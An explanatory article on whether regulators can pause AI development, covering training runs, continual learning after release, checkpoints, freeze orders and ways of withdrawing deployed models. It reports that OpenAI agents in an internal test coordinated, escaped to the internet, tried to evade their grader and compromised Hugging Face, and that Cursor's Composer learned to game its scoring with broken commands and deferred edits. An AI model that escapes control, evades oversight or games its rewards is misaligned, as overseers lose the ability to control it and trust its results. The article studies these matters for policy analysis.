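# Can Regulators Pause AI Development?

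## What does it mean to pause AI?

An AI pause is a temporary stop to an activity that produces or spreads AI systems, such as training new ones or offering them to the public. The idea reached a wide audience in 2023, when researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on larger training runs. It returned in 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build ways to slow development. People disagree about whether a regulator could carry out a pause, and some of the doubts are more about the technology than the law.

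One common argument holds that a brief pause is impossible in principle because machine-learning systems get their abilities from data, and the data never stop arriving. On this view, when a government orders a halt, the public keeps typing into the systems already in use, copies keep running on computers the government cannot see, and the systems keep improving from all of it. Unlike a factory closed for inspection, an AI system would change during the pause, so a regulator that returned after six months would find a different and more capable system than the one it meant to examine. In its strongest form, the argument does not assume lobbying, weak enforcement or foreign rivals, and would hold even if every company obeyed.

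The premise circulates mostly in loose form. Pascal's newsletter post *AI systems evolve through data interaction* collects chatbots' answers about regulation and takes its headline from one of them, which shows only that the idea is in circulation. People in the field who doubt a pause usually argue something else. In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, Greg Benson, a computer scientist at the University of San Francisco, says a pause is "virtually impossible at this point" because of the speed of the technology and the growing ease with which individuals can build and run their own models. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the law-and-economics institute ICLE, bases its case on what officials do not and cannot know about such a fast-moving technology. Both objections are about people, whereas the argument from learning is about the machines, so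 technical facts can settle much of it.

The other side also uses the image of a brake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the BBC in June 2026 that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* took this as a call for a global freeze. According to a fuller account of the interview on the news site MyJoyOnline, he asked only for "the option to be able to take your foot off the gas", with government policy to keep people in control. The argument from learning, by contrast, is that a brake would not work even if the industry had one.

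### From training run to public use

A large language model such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out as random numbers. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with what actually came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Later stages of training replace raw text with tasks and graded answers, but the weights are still adjusted according to how the output scores. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which they can resume.

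All this takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Engineers measure a training run's compute by counting the individual operations it performs. As a rough illustration, a recent chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, and a training run might get 40 percent of that. A hundred thousand such chips would then perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in AI rules, in about a month.

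A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. The weights of the largest models that anyone may download take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable drive. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips multiply a user's question through the weights and produce an answer one fragment at a time. Ordinarily the weights don't change with use. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because the software feeds the earlier messages back to the model with each new one, but this changes only the input. (Continual learning, in which a developer keeps updating the weights from new data after release, would be an exception.) Inference needs far less hardware than training. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few.

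Deployment means making a model available for use, and one set of weights can have several deployments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how legal systems halt dangerous machinery, describes how Anthropic deployed one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was the same model with classifiers, filtering programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier to counter the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

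### Five things a pause could stop

The June order restricted access but, as Anthropic described it, did not require any training run to stop. A different order could have stopped training without restricting access. "Pausing AI" can refer to stopping any of at least five activities, and in practice one can stop while others continue.

Most proposals would pause training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the term "Compute Pause Button" for a temporary halt to training beyond a set amount of compute. In the regime Barnett sketches, states prohibit training above such a threshold, but everyone can keep using existing models that are not dangerous in themselves. Companies can also stop their own runs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security incident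 in July 2026 forced the company to pause its model training.

A pause could separately target updates to released models. Developers sometimes replace the public version with one they have trained further, or change the filters around it. A regulator could freeze the version in use, but a ban on all changes would also block repairs. Fable 5, for example, became available again because Anthropic changed its safeguards, which such a ban would have prevented.

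Regulators can also pause public access, as the Commerce Department's order did for about three weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. Withdrawing a model works when the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model over the internet. It is much less effective for an open-weight model, because people who downloaded it still have it.

A company can keep using a model internally when the public has no access to it, and the July incident shows why that matters. Perez recounts that during an internal test of hacking ability, some 1,200 OpenAI agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) found a way to communicate, got onto the open internet and tried to evade the program that graded them. Seven hundred of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved was a research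 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releasing it would have made no difference. OpenAI instead stopped using it internally, saying afterwards that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Research is the hardest of the five to pin down, because much of it consists of ideas, code and small experiments. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit on the size of training runs blocks less over time. Barnett thinks governments could probably do without research restrictions for a few months, but not for much longer. He concedes that the restrictions would be difficult to enforce. He suggests keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which could be intrusive.

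The argument from learning treats all five as one, because it draws a conclusion about all of them from a premise about changes to models already in use. Suppose the premise were true, and every public chatbot adjusted its weights each night using that day's conversations. A regulator could still order a company not to start its next large training run, which is a separate job and needs thousands of chips. It could order the company to switch off the nightly adjustment, which is itself a small training run that somebody has to schedule and pay for. Or it could close public access, which would leave no conversations to learn from.

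The argument is stronger for models good enough to do AI research. Barnett points out that such a model could drive rapid progress in methods through inference alone. A pause that stopped training but allowed companies to run their best models internally would let much of that progress continue, although no model's weights would change until someone used the new methods in a training run. The problem is that such an order covers too little. Perez makes a similar point about systems of agents under many operators, where a stop at one point "may leave the activity running elsewhere".

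### The open letters of 2023 and 2026

The best-known request for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. It called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, so GPT-4 could stay on sale and smaller projects could continue.

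Companies went on to train more powerful systems, and no government imposed the moratorium. Part of the problem was the wording. A regulator needs to know in advance which training runs to forbid, but nobody can measure how powerful a system is before training it. Later proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* set the limit by compute instead, which a company can calculate before it starts. Enforcement was also a worry. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that a US moratorium would rely on self-reporting, with no easy way even to list the companies and universities that should report, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. That seems right for small projects but less convincing for a run on tens of thousands of chips, although somebody would still have to look for it. Neither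 objection concerns systems that keep learning.

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Bloggers recorded 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Still, the signatories were a small minority of staff, by one count 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its laboratory DeepMind.

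The letter's signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that development could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support joint work between countries on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development altogether. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, and its signatories disagree about whether there should ever be one. One OpenAI researcher who signed wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite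 ban, while another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. thezvi thinks the modest wording made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it understated the danger.

The signatories agree with the sceptics that in July 2026 nobody had the means to slow the whole frontier. But they attribute this to competition and missing tools, and it would make little sense to ask a government to build those tools if trained systems kept improving whatever anyone ordered. Many of the signatories train models for a living, so they are well placed to know whether a training run can stop. Their judgement on policy deserves some caution, because their employers have commercial interests in how any slowdown is arranged. The companies have since gone further. According to VandeHei and Allen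 (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Amodei made proposals in September, and then on a single day at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits.

To assess the argument from learning, we therefore first need to know whether a model's weights change after release and, if so, who changes them. If the weights mostly stay the same, we still need to know whether an operator can cleanly halt a training run or withdraw a model, whether any authority has the power to order this, and how an outsider could verify that it had happened. Even a pause that met all these conditions might achieve little if research continued in the meantime or rival countries did not stop.

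## Do trained systems keep learning after they are released?

Most trained systems do not keep learning after they are released. A general-purpose chatbot's weights stay the same from release until the developer replaces them, however many people use it. Some other systems do change with use, a few of them several times a day, because a company runs a process that updates them. A model with fixed weights can also get better at a job if the software around it keeps notes on earlier attempts. A regulator would have to stop each of these kinds of learning in a different way.

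### Why using a model does not train it

A very simple model might have a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. If w is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 9, a training program measures the error, here the square of the gap, (6 − 9)² = 9. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. It is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w slightly lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the program raises w to 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18. An input of 3 then gives 6.54, which is closer to 9.

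Training a language model repeats this process with billions of weights, and the error depends on how much probability the model gave to the text that came next. Inference only does the multiplication. If w is 2 and a user enters 3, the output is 6. Nobody has supplied a right answer, so the software has no error to measure and doesn't update w, which stays the same for every user.

The machines that serve users could not easily train the model. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it also stores a gradient and running averages for each one. Running the model takes two bytes or fewer per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that is about 16 terabytes for training and two or fewer for running it, and training also has to keep intermediate results in memory. A popular chatbot also runs as many identical copies, and a change to one would reach the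 others only if someone copied it across.

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Because the model is frozen, a safety test remains valid until the next version. Even telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, although the developer may save the comment and use it in later training.

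Researchers who want models to keep learning describe the present in the same way. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on their own experience after release, says that a deployed model currently "gains nothing from these interactions". In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses graded attempts, typically stop learning once they are in use, and argue that they should continue. These researchers have a reason to stress the gap, since they want to fill it, but nobody would need to propose methods for learning from use if it happened by itself.

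### Context and memory

A chatbot can still learn after it is released. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, groups the ways this can happen by how long the effect lasts. Text in the current conversation affects the chatbot's answers until the session ends. Information stored outside the model, such as a file of notes about the user, carries over from one session to the next. Changes to the model's weights last until someone reverses them. The paper calls all three continual learning, but many writers use the term only for changes to the weights, and which definition is used matters a great deal to a regulator.

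The first two work through the model's input. If the assistant has a memory feature, the software looks up saved notes (such as "prefers short answers") and adds the relevant ones to the conversation. Retrieval does the same with documents or web pages. The input can change with every message, without an engineer doing anything. These changes are also easy to undo. A new conversation starts with an empty context, the user or the company can delete the notes, and the company can switch memory off for everyone.

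A model can get much better at tasks by drawing on records of its earlier attempts, even if its weights stay fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through context with learning through weights, using a small open-weight model and 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. The model met the tasks one after another, and the researchers scored it on each before it could learn anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. The model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time with no learning, 37.0 percent when the researchers updated its weights along the way, and 49.4 percent when they kept the weights fixed and put records of earlier attempts into its input. Doing both gave 51.6 percent, though adding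 the weight updates helped in only about two thirds of the runs.

Frontier models learn much less from experience than they could. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on series of related problems. In one series, the model answers forty questions about a database with deliberately cryptic table names, and the researchers rename the tables halfway through. They measured how much better each system scored when it could draw on earlier problems than when it started fresh each time, as a share of the most it could have gained. The best system captured 25.4 percent of the possible gain by keeping the whole record in context. A purpose-built memory system that cost more to run than any other captured 8.6 percent. A common failure was sticking to an early wrong guess after feedback had contradicted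 it. Newer models may well do better.

The argument from learning has some basis, because assistants could keep improving at particular users' work if a regulator froze only the weights. In Mirtaheri's experiment, this kind of improvement was larger than the kind a freeze would prevent. But it consists of stored text notes, which a company can read, limit and erase. The notes mostly concern one code library or one database, and they help only the users who have them, unless the company pools them.

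### Updates that companies run

Developers use conversations to train later models. They collect transcripts and ratings, train a new version on a selection of them, test it and release it, usually weeks or months after the conversations. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality of its model GPT-4o in about a year. It trained the update released on April 25, 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. The ratings helped change the model only because OpenAI trained on them, and OpenAI could reverse the change because it still had the old weights.

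Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has cut this cycle to about five hours, so users may get several versions of its model in a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Cursor engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on live use. Cursor's software records what users do with Composer's suggestions. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions, turns them into scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that it has not become worse, and deploys it if the results are good.

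Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the clearest case of continual learning in a commercial language model. The measured effects were modest. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents.

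Live training also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the scoring. A safety test of one checkpoint would have missed a habit that appeared a few checkpoints later. Cursor could easily stop the process by cancelling the training job or not deploying the result, and users would stay on the checkpoint they have.

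Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, can update faster still. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a system called Monolith that trains on users' clicks as they arrive. About once a minute, it copies the newly trained values for individual users and items to the servers that choose what to show. It copies the rest of the model about once a day. This nearly fits the argument from learning, since the public's behaviour changes the system almost at once. But the learning still depends on a training job and on the copying. If the company stops the copying, the servers keep using the last values they received, and the recommendations slowly go out of date.

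### Could a model update itself?

In all these cases, the company trains the model separately from serving it. Test-time training would remove that separation by changing weights while the model works on a user's task. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model's weights stay fixed. Such a system would learn while answering, so there would be no nightly training job to cancel. The operator would have to turn off the module's updates in software or reset the module to its original state at the start of each session.

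The main obstacle to learning after release is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so adjusting them for something new damages what it learned before, including its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no barrier separates the weights behind a model's refusals from those behind its abilities, so a model that learned freely from its users could gradually stop refusing dangerous requests. Hostile users could also teach it things deliberately.

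Engineers limit the damage by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones, which is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Mirtaheri's team did this, and with one of the two training methods they tried, the model still averaged 27.1 percent, slightly worse than with no learning. But according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), training directly on real conversations made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities. Google's Nested Learning, which lets some layers of a network change quickly and others slowly, reduced forgetting in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

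Companies also have a commercial reason not to change a released model. Customers test a model before they build on it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a model learn after release is the loss of certification, because every test report and outside approval applies to one particular set of weights.

Frontier developers have therefore been slow to adopt continual learning, as far as outsiders can tell. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe context and memory as already widely used, but changing the weights after release as a subject of research. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, but in November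 of that year Mirtaheri and colleagues were still asking whether a model with nine billion weights should learn continually at all.

One possible exception is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. A vendor's blog post, Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, repeats Musk's claim of weekly upgrades in early 2026 and says that they drew on real-world use. SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor, with which it trained Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The blog is weak evidence, and a weekly upgrade would most likely be a new version that the company trains and ships, as with Composer but less often. Users usually cannot tell when a company has replaced the model behind a familiar name, so a regulator would need to ask the company.

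### A freeze order, step by step

Suppose a company runs an assistant for office work. The assistant keeps notes on each user, and every Tuesday the company gives it new weights, trained on the past week's conversations. On a Wednesday, a regulator orders the company to freeze the assistant for six months.

The weekly updates stop at once. Engineers cancel the job that would have produced next Tuesday's weights, and the servers go on using this week's. Over six months, the company skips about 26 updates. An inspector can check that the weights stay the same by using a standard program to compute a short fingerprint of the weights file on the first day and again on the last. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprints will differ. The inspector also has to make sure that the servers are using this file, which is harder. At the end of the six months, the weights are exactly the same, whereas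 the argument from learning implies that the regulator should come back to a different and more capable model.

The order leaves the assistant open to the public, so people keep using it and it keeps responding to what they type. It also keeps adding to its notes, unless the order covers memory. If the order does cover memory, the company can stop the assistant from writing new notes while letting it read the old ones, or it can delete all the notes, which would annoy users who rely on them. The web pages and company documents that the assistant looks up will change during the six months regardless of the order. Keeping those changes from reaching the assistant would mean cutting it off from search, which few regulators would want.

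The company could also change the assistant's behaviour without touching the weights or the notes. Most assistants follow hidden instructions that the developer's staff can rewrite in minutes. Staff can also give the assistant a new tool, such as the ability to run code, which may extend its abilities more than several weeks of training. An order that only forbids changing the weights would permit both, while a ban on every change would block repairs such as the one to Fable 5. A sensible order would list the parts that must not change and let the company make security fixes after telling the regulator.

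After a six-month freeze, the company would also have 26 weeks of transcripts that it had not trained on, and it could use them all in one large update when the order ended. The regulator could prevent this by forbidding the company to keep the transcripts or train on them later, but it would have to think of this in advance. Research in the rest of the company, including research that AI systems carry out, would also continue. A freeze order is therefore easy to carry out for the weights, but it needs careful drafting to cover things like transcripts and research.

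### When every user has a different model

The example assumes that everyone uses the same set of weights. The argument from learning is stronger if each user's copy learns separately. Wilf-Townsend describes how this would affect regulation, but he treats it as a possible future problem and does not claim that it would make a pause impossible.

Rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 decide which models to cover partly by how much compute was used to train them. If a model could gain abilities in use, training compute would be a less reliable guide to what it can do, and regulators would have at least as many models to classify as there are users. An audit before release would describe a model no longer in use. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model that slowly acquires dangerous knowledge through long use at a university laboratory or drug company, without anyone intending it.

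Responsibility would become harder to assign, too. In another of his examples, a developer takes effective steps to keep its model from discriminating by race. A software firm adapts the model for insurers, and over months of use by an insurance agent, it learns to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change without intending to and could hardly have detected it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Regulators now focus on AI companies because those companies both understand and control their models, which would no longer be true if the models learned from each user.

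Small changes can also have wide effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which a developer rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality and the model began to mention goblins more often. That was harmless, but other researchers found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave much more widely. An auditor therefore could not assume that a copy that had learned only about insurance, for example, would handle other subjects as it did before.

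How much this would hinder a pause depends largely on where the individual copies run. If the developer hosts them, it can stop the learning for all its users with one change to its software, and it can return every copy to the version that passed the audit. Going back to that version removes all the later lessons at once, so it avoids the problem of removing a single harmful lesson from a model's weights, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns nobody knows how to do reliably. Losing six months of personalisation is a fairly small harm to a user. If the copies run on users' own computers, the developer can do neither. A regulator could still stop the next large training run, but it could not freeze the models people already had.

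The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests some less drastic controls. One is to limit how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it exceeds that limit. Others are to log what a model learns after release, and to keep safety behaviour in a part of the model that does not learn. The Initiative says that none of these is fully developed. Measuring drift is especially difficult because a tiny change in the weights can matter much more than a large one.

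### How the FDA regulates software that changes

Medical regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software, including software used to find tumours in scans. Its discussion paper of April 2019 distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same result whenever they receive the same input and do not change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change as they learn from use. The AI software the agency had allowed onto the market by then was typically locked.

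A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before significantly changing a medical device, which would make it impractical to sell software that improved every week. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to accept planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

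In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to include three things in a plan: the specific changes they intend to make; how they will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans from two makes of scanner might let the manufacturer retrain it for a third make, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The guidance also allows for updates that software makes automatically and for versions that differ from one hospital to another, so the FDA treats both continual learning and divergence as things that can be regulated.

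The same approach would suit a product like Composer fairly well. Cursor already tests each checkpoint before release, and a regulator could approve the tests and limits in advance instead of reviewing several versions a day. The regulator could also suspend the plan, which would in effect pause learning while users kept the last approved version.

A general-purpose model is a harder case. The tumour software has one job, and hospitals can measure how well it performs. People use a chatbot for thousands of things, too many for a plan to list, so its plan would have to focus on what must not change, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. Tests for such changes are much less settled than tests of tumour detection. The FDA can also insist on a plan because manufacturers control the updates and need the agency's permission to sell a device, whereas someone who retrains a downloaded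 model at home needs nobody's permission.

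## Can a training run or a deployed model be switched off?

Engineers can stop a training run within minutes and resume it later from a saved copy, with little work lost. Whether anyone can stop a released model depends on who holds the weights. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an evening, but once thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall their copies.

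### How thousands of chips train one model

Llama 3 dates from 2024, but Meta described its training in unusual detail. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 chips. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes up about 810 gigabytes. Each chip had only 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta spread the model across many of them. In the main set-up, 128 chips together held one copy of the model, and 128 such groups each processed different text.

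In each round of this work, called a step, the groups together processed about 16 million tokens. Each group calculated how its share of the text would change the weights, the groups added up their results over the network, and every chip applied the combined change. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a step needed about 4 × 10^19 operations. The chips together performed about 6.6 × 10^18 per second, so a step took around six seconds.

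No group of chips can begin the next step until all the groups have finished the current one, so one slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and one broken chip can stop the whole job. But at the end of each step all the groups have the same weights, so engineers have a clean stopping point every few seconds.

### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, also lists the running averages that help set the size of each adjustment, the state of the random-number generators, the number of steps completed and the position reached in the data. Without that position, the model might train on some of the same data twice. For a job on 512 chips, the handbook recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes, in the background while training continues, and keeping only the last three. Some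 teams keep many more. The developers of K2, an open model with 65 billion weights, saved 360, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025).

Saving a training run is quick even for a large model. Training needs 16 bytes per weight, so the full state of Llama 3 comes to about 6.5 terabytes. Meta's storage system could sustain writes of two terabytes per second, enough to save it all in a few seconds.

Meta's engineers often had to restart their training run, which stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven of the stops were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings, and the other 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the stops without much human help. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97 percent over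 three months on a smaller cluster of 9,600 chips, although its software detected more than 44,000 failures in that time.

Restarting gets harder as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's more recent experience. On about 32,000 chips, 95 to 97 percent of the time was useful. On 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes, and a full restart took up to ten minutes. Reconnecting the chips alone took more than three minutes, and the first training step after a restart could take several more. That left eight useful minutes in every 18, or 44 percent.

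Meta solved this by letting part of the run fail without stopping the rest. The new system divides the chips into large groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip breaks, only its group drops out, and it rejoins after loading the current state from the others. Useful time rose to 80 percent. The groups can sit in different buildings, so an outsider who cut off one building would now only slow the run, whereas before that might have stopped it entirely. The company's engineers can still end the job everywhere with one command.

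To carry out a government order, a company would let the run reach its next checkpoint, end the job and keep the checkpoint in storage. If it cut the power instead, it would lose the work since the last checkpoint, usually a few minutes' worth. A sudden stop could also strain the power grid. Meta found that when all its chips started or stopped together, power use could change by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Today's clusters are much larger, so a company would do better to shut down in stages and warn the grid operator.

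Meta's interruptions lasted minutes. During a six-month halt, the company would probably use the chips for other work and move its staff to other projects, and the training text would be half a year older when the run resumed. But a checkpoint does not decay, and engineers can load it onto a different number of chips. Meta ran parts of the Llama 3 training on 8,192 chips and other parts on 16,384.

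A halted run also leaves the company with a usable model. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the finished product. An order that only required the company to stop the run would let it use that checkpoint internally and perhaps improve it with a small amount of further training.

### What an idle cluster costs

Companies have a strong financial reason to resist a halt. The H100, the type of chip Meta used for Llama 3, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar price of $2.82. At $2.74 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $6.6 million a day, or about $1.2 billion over six months.

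Newer chips cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put one of Nvidia's later models at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost almost $23 million a day, though large customers probably pay less. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips of mixed ages. That is a little under $7.80 per chip per hour, or about $41 million a day for the whole cluster.

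A company would save little on electricity by comparison. Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts, so 100,000 of its chips draw about 136 megawatts. Even at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, switching them off would save about $330,000 a day.

These sums overstate the cost of an order that stops only training, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers. Customer demand was strong in 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had planned for its usage to grow tenfold, but that in the first quarter it was growing at an 80-fold annual rate. The company had to limit how much its customers could use. But if every large developer had to stop training at once, the freed chips would probably lower rental prices. A company would lose more from the delay to its next model, which is much harder to price.

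### Withdrawing a released model

Politicians often call the means of stopping a released model a "kill switch". According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the company would disable or slow down various technical processes rather than use a physical switch. Where the model runs determines which processes these are and who controls them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What remains |
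|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer | Within hours | The developer's copy of the weights |
| On a partner's cloud | The partner, at the developer's request | Within hours | Weights on the partner's servers |
| On a customer's premises | The customer | Quickly, if the customer agrees | The customer's copy |
| In agents during a task | The agents' operator, or whoever serves the model | At the next request to the model | Half-finished work and any programs the agents started |
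| On computers of people who downloaded it | Each person with a copy | No way to stop all copies | Every copy |

Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving a US government order in June 2026. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Those hours included talks with officials, so the technical work may have taken much less time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

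Other companies also had to act, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable 5 through their own clouds. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's record, shows that about four hours after the order, Amazon posted a notice telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for everyone in all regions. Vercel, which resells access to many models, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. Access through partners also had to be restored separately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set a date for the company's own products but promised access on the partners' clouds only "as quickly as possible". These partners cooperated. If one had refused, it would still have had the model on its own machines, and Anthropic would have needed a contract or a court to make it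 stop.

A copy on a customer's premises is further out of reach, particularly if the customer's network is isolated from the outside. In April 2026, Anthropic told a US appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The company also said it could not see the deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had called the company a security risk that might interfere with military operations. But the claim is technically plausible, because a model on a customer's isolated computers can run without its developer, and only the customer can stop it.

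### Throttling, suspension and the cost to users

A company has several options between full service and shutdown. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern models while they run, describes a sequence: limit how fast people can use the model, suspend a particular customer, retire one version of the model with notice, and close the whole platform in a catastrophe. It finds that Anthropic has a written procedure for slowing, suspending and then cutting off customers who misuse its models.

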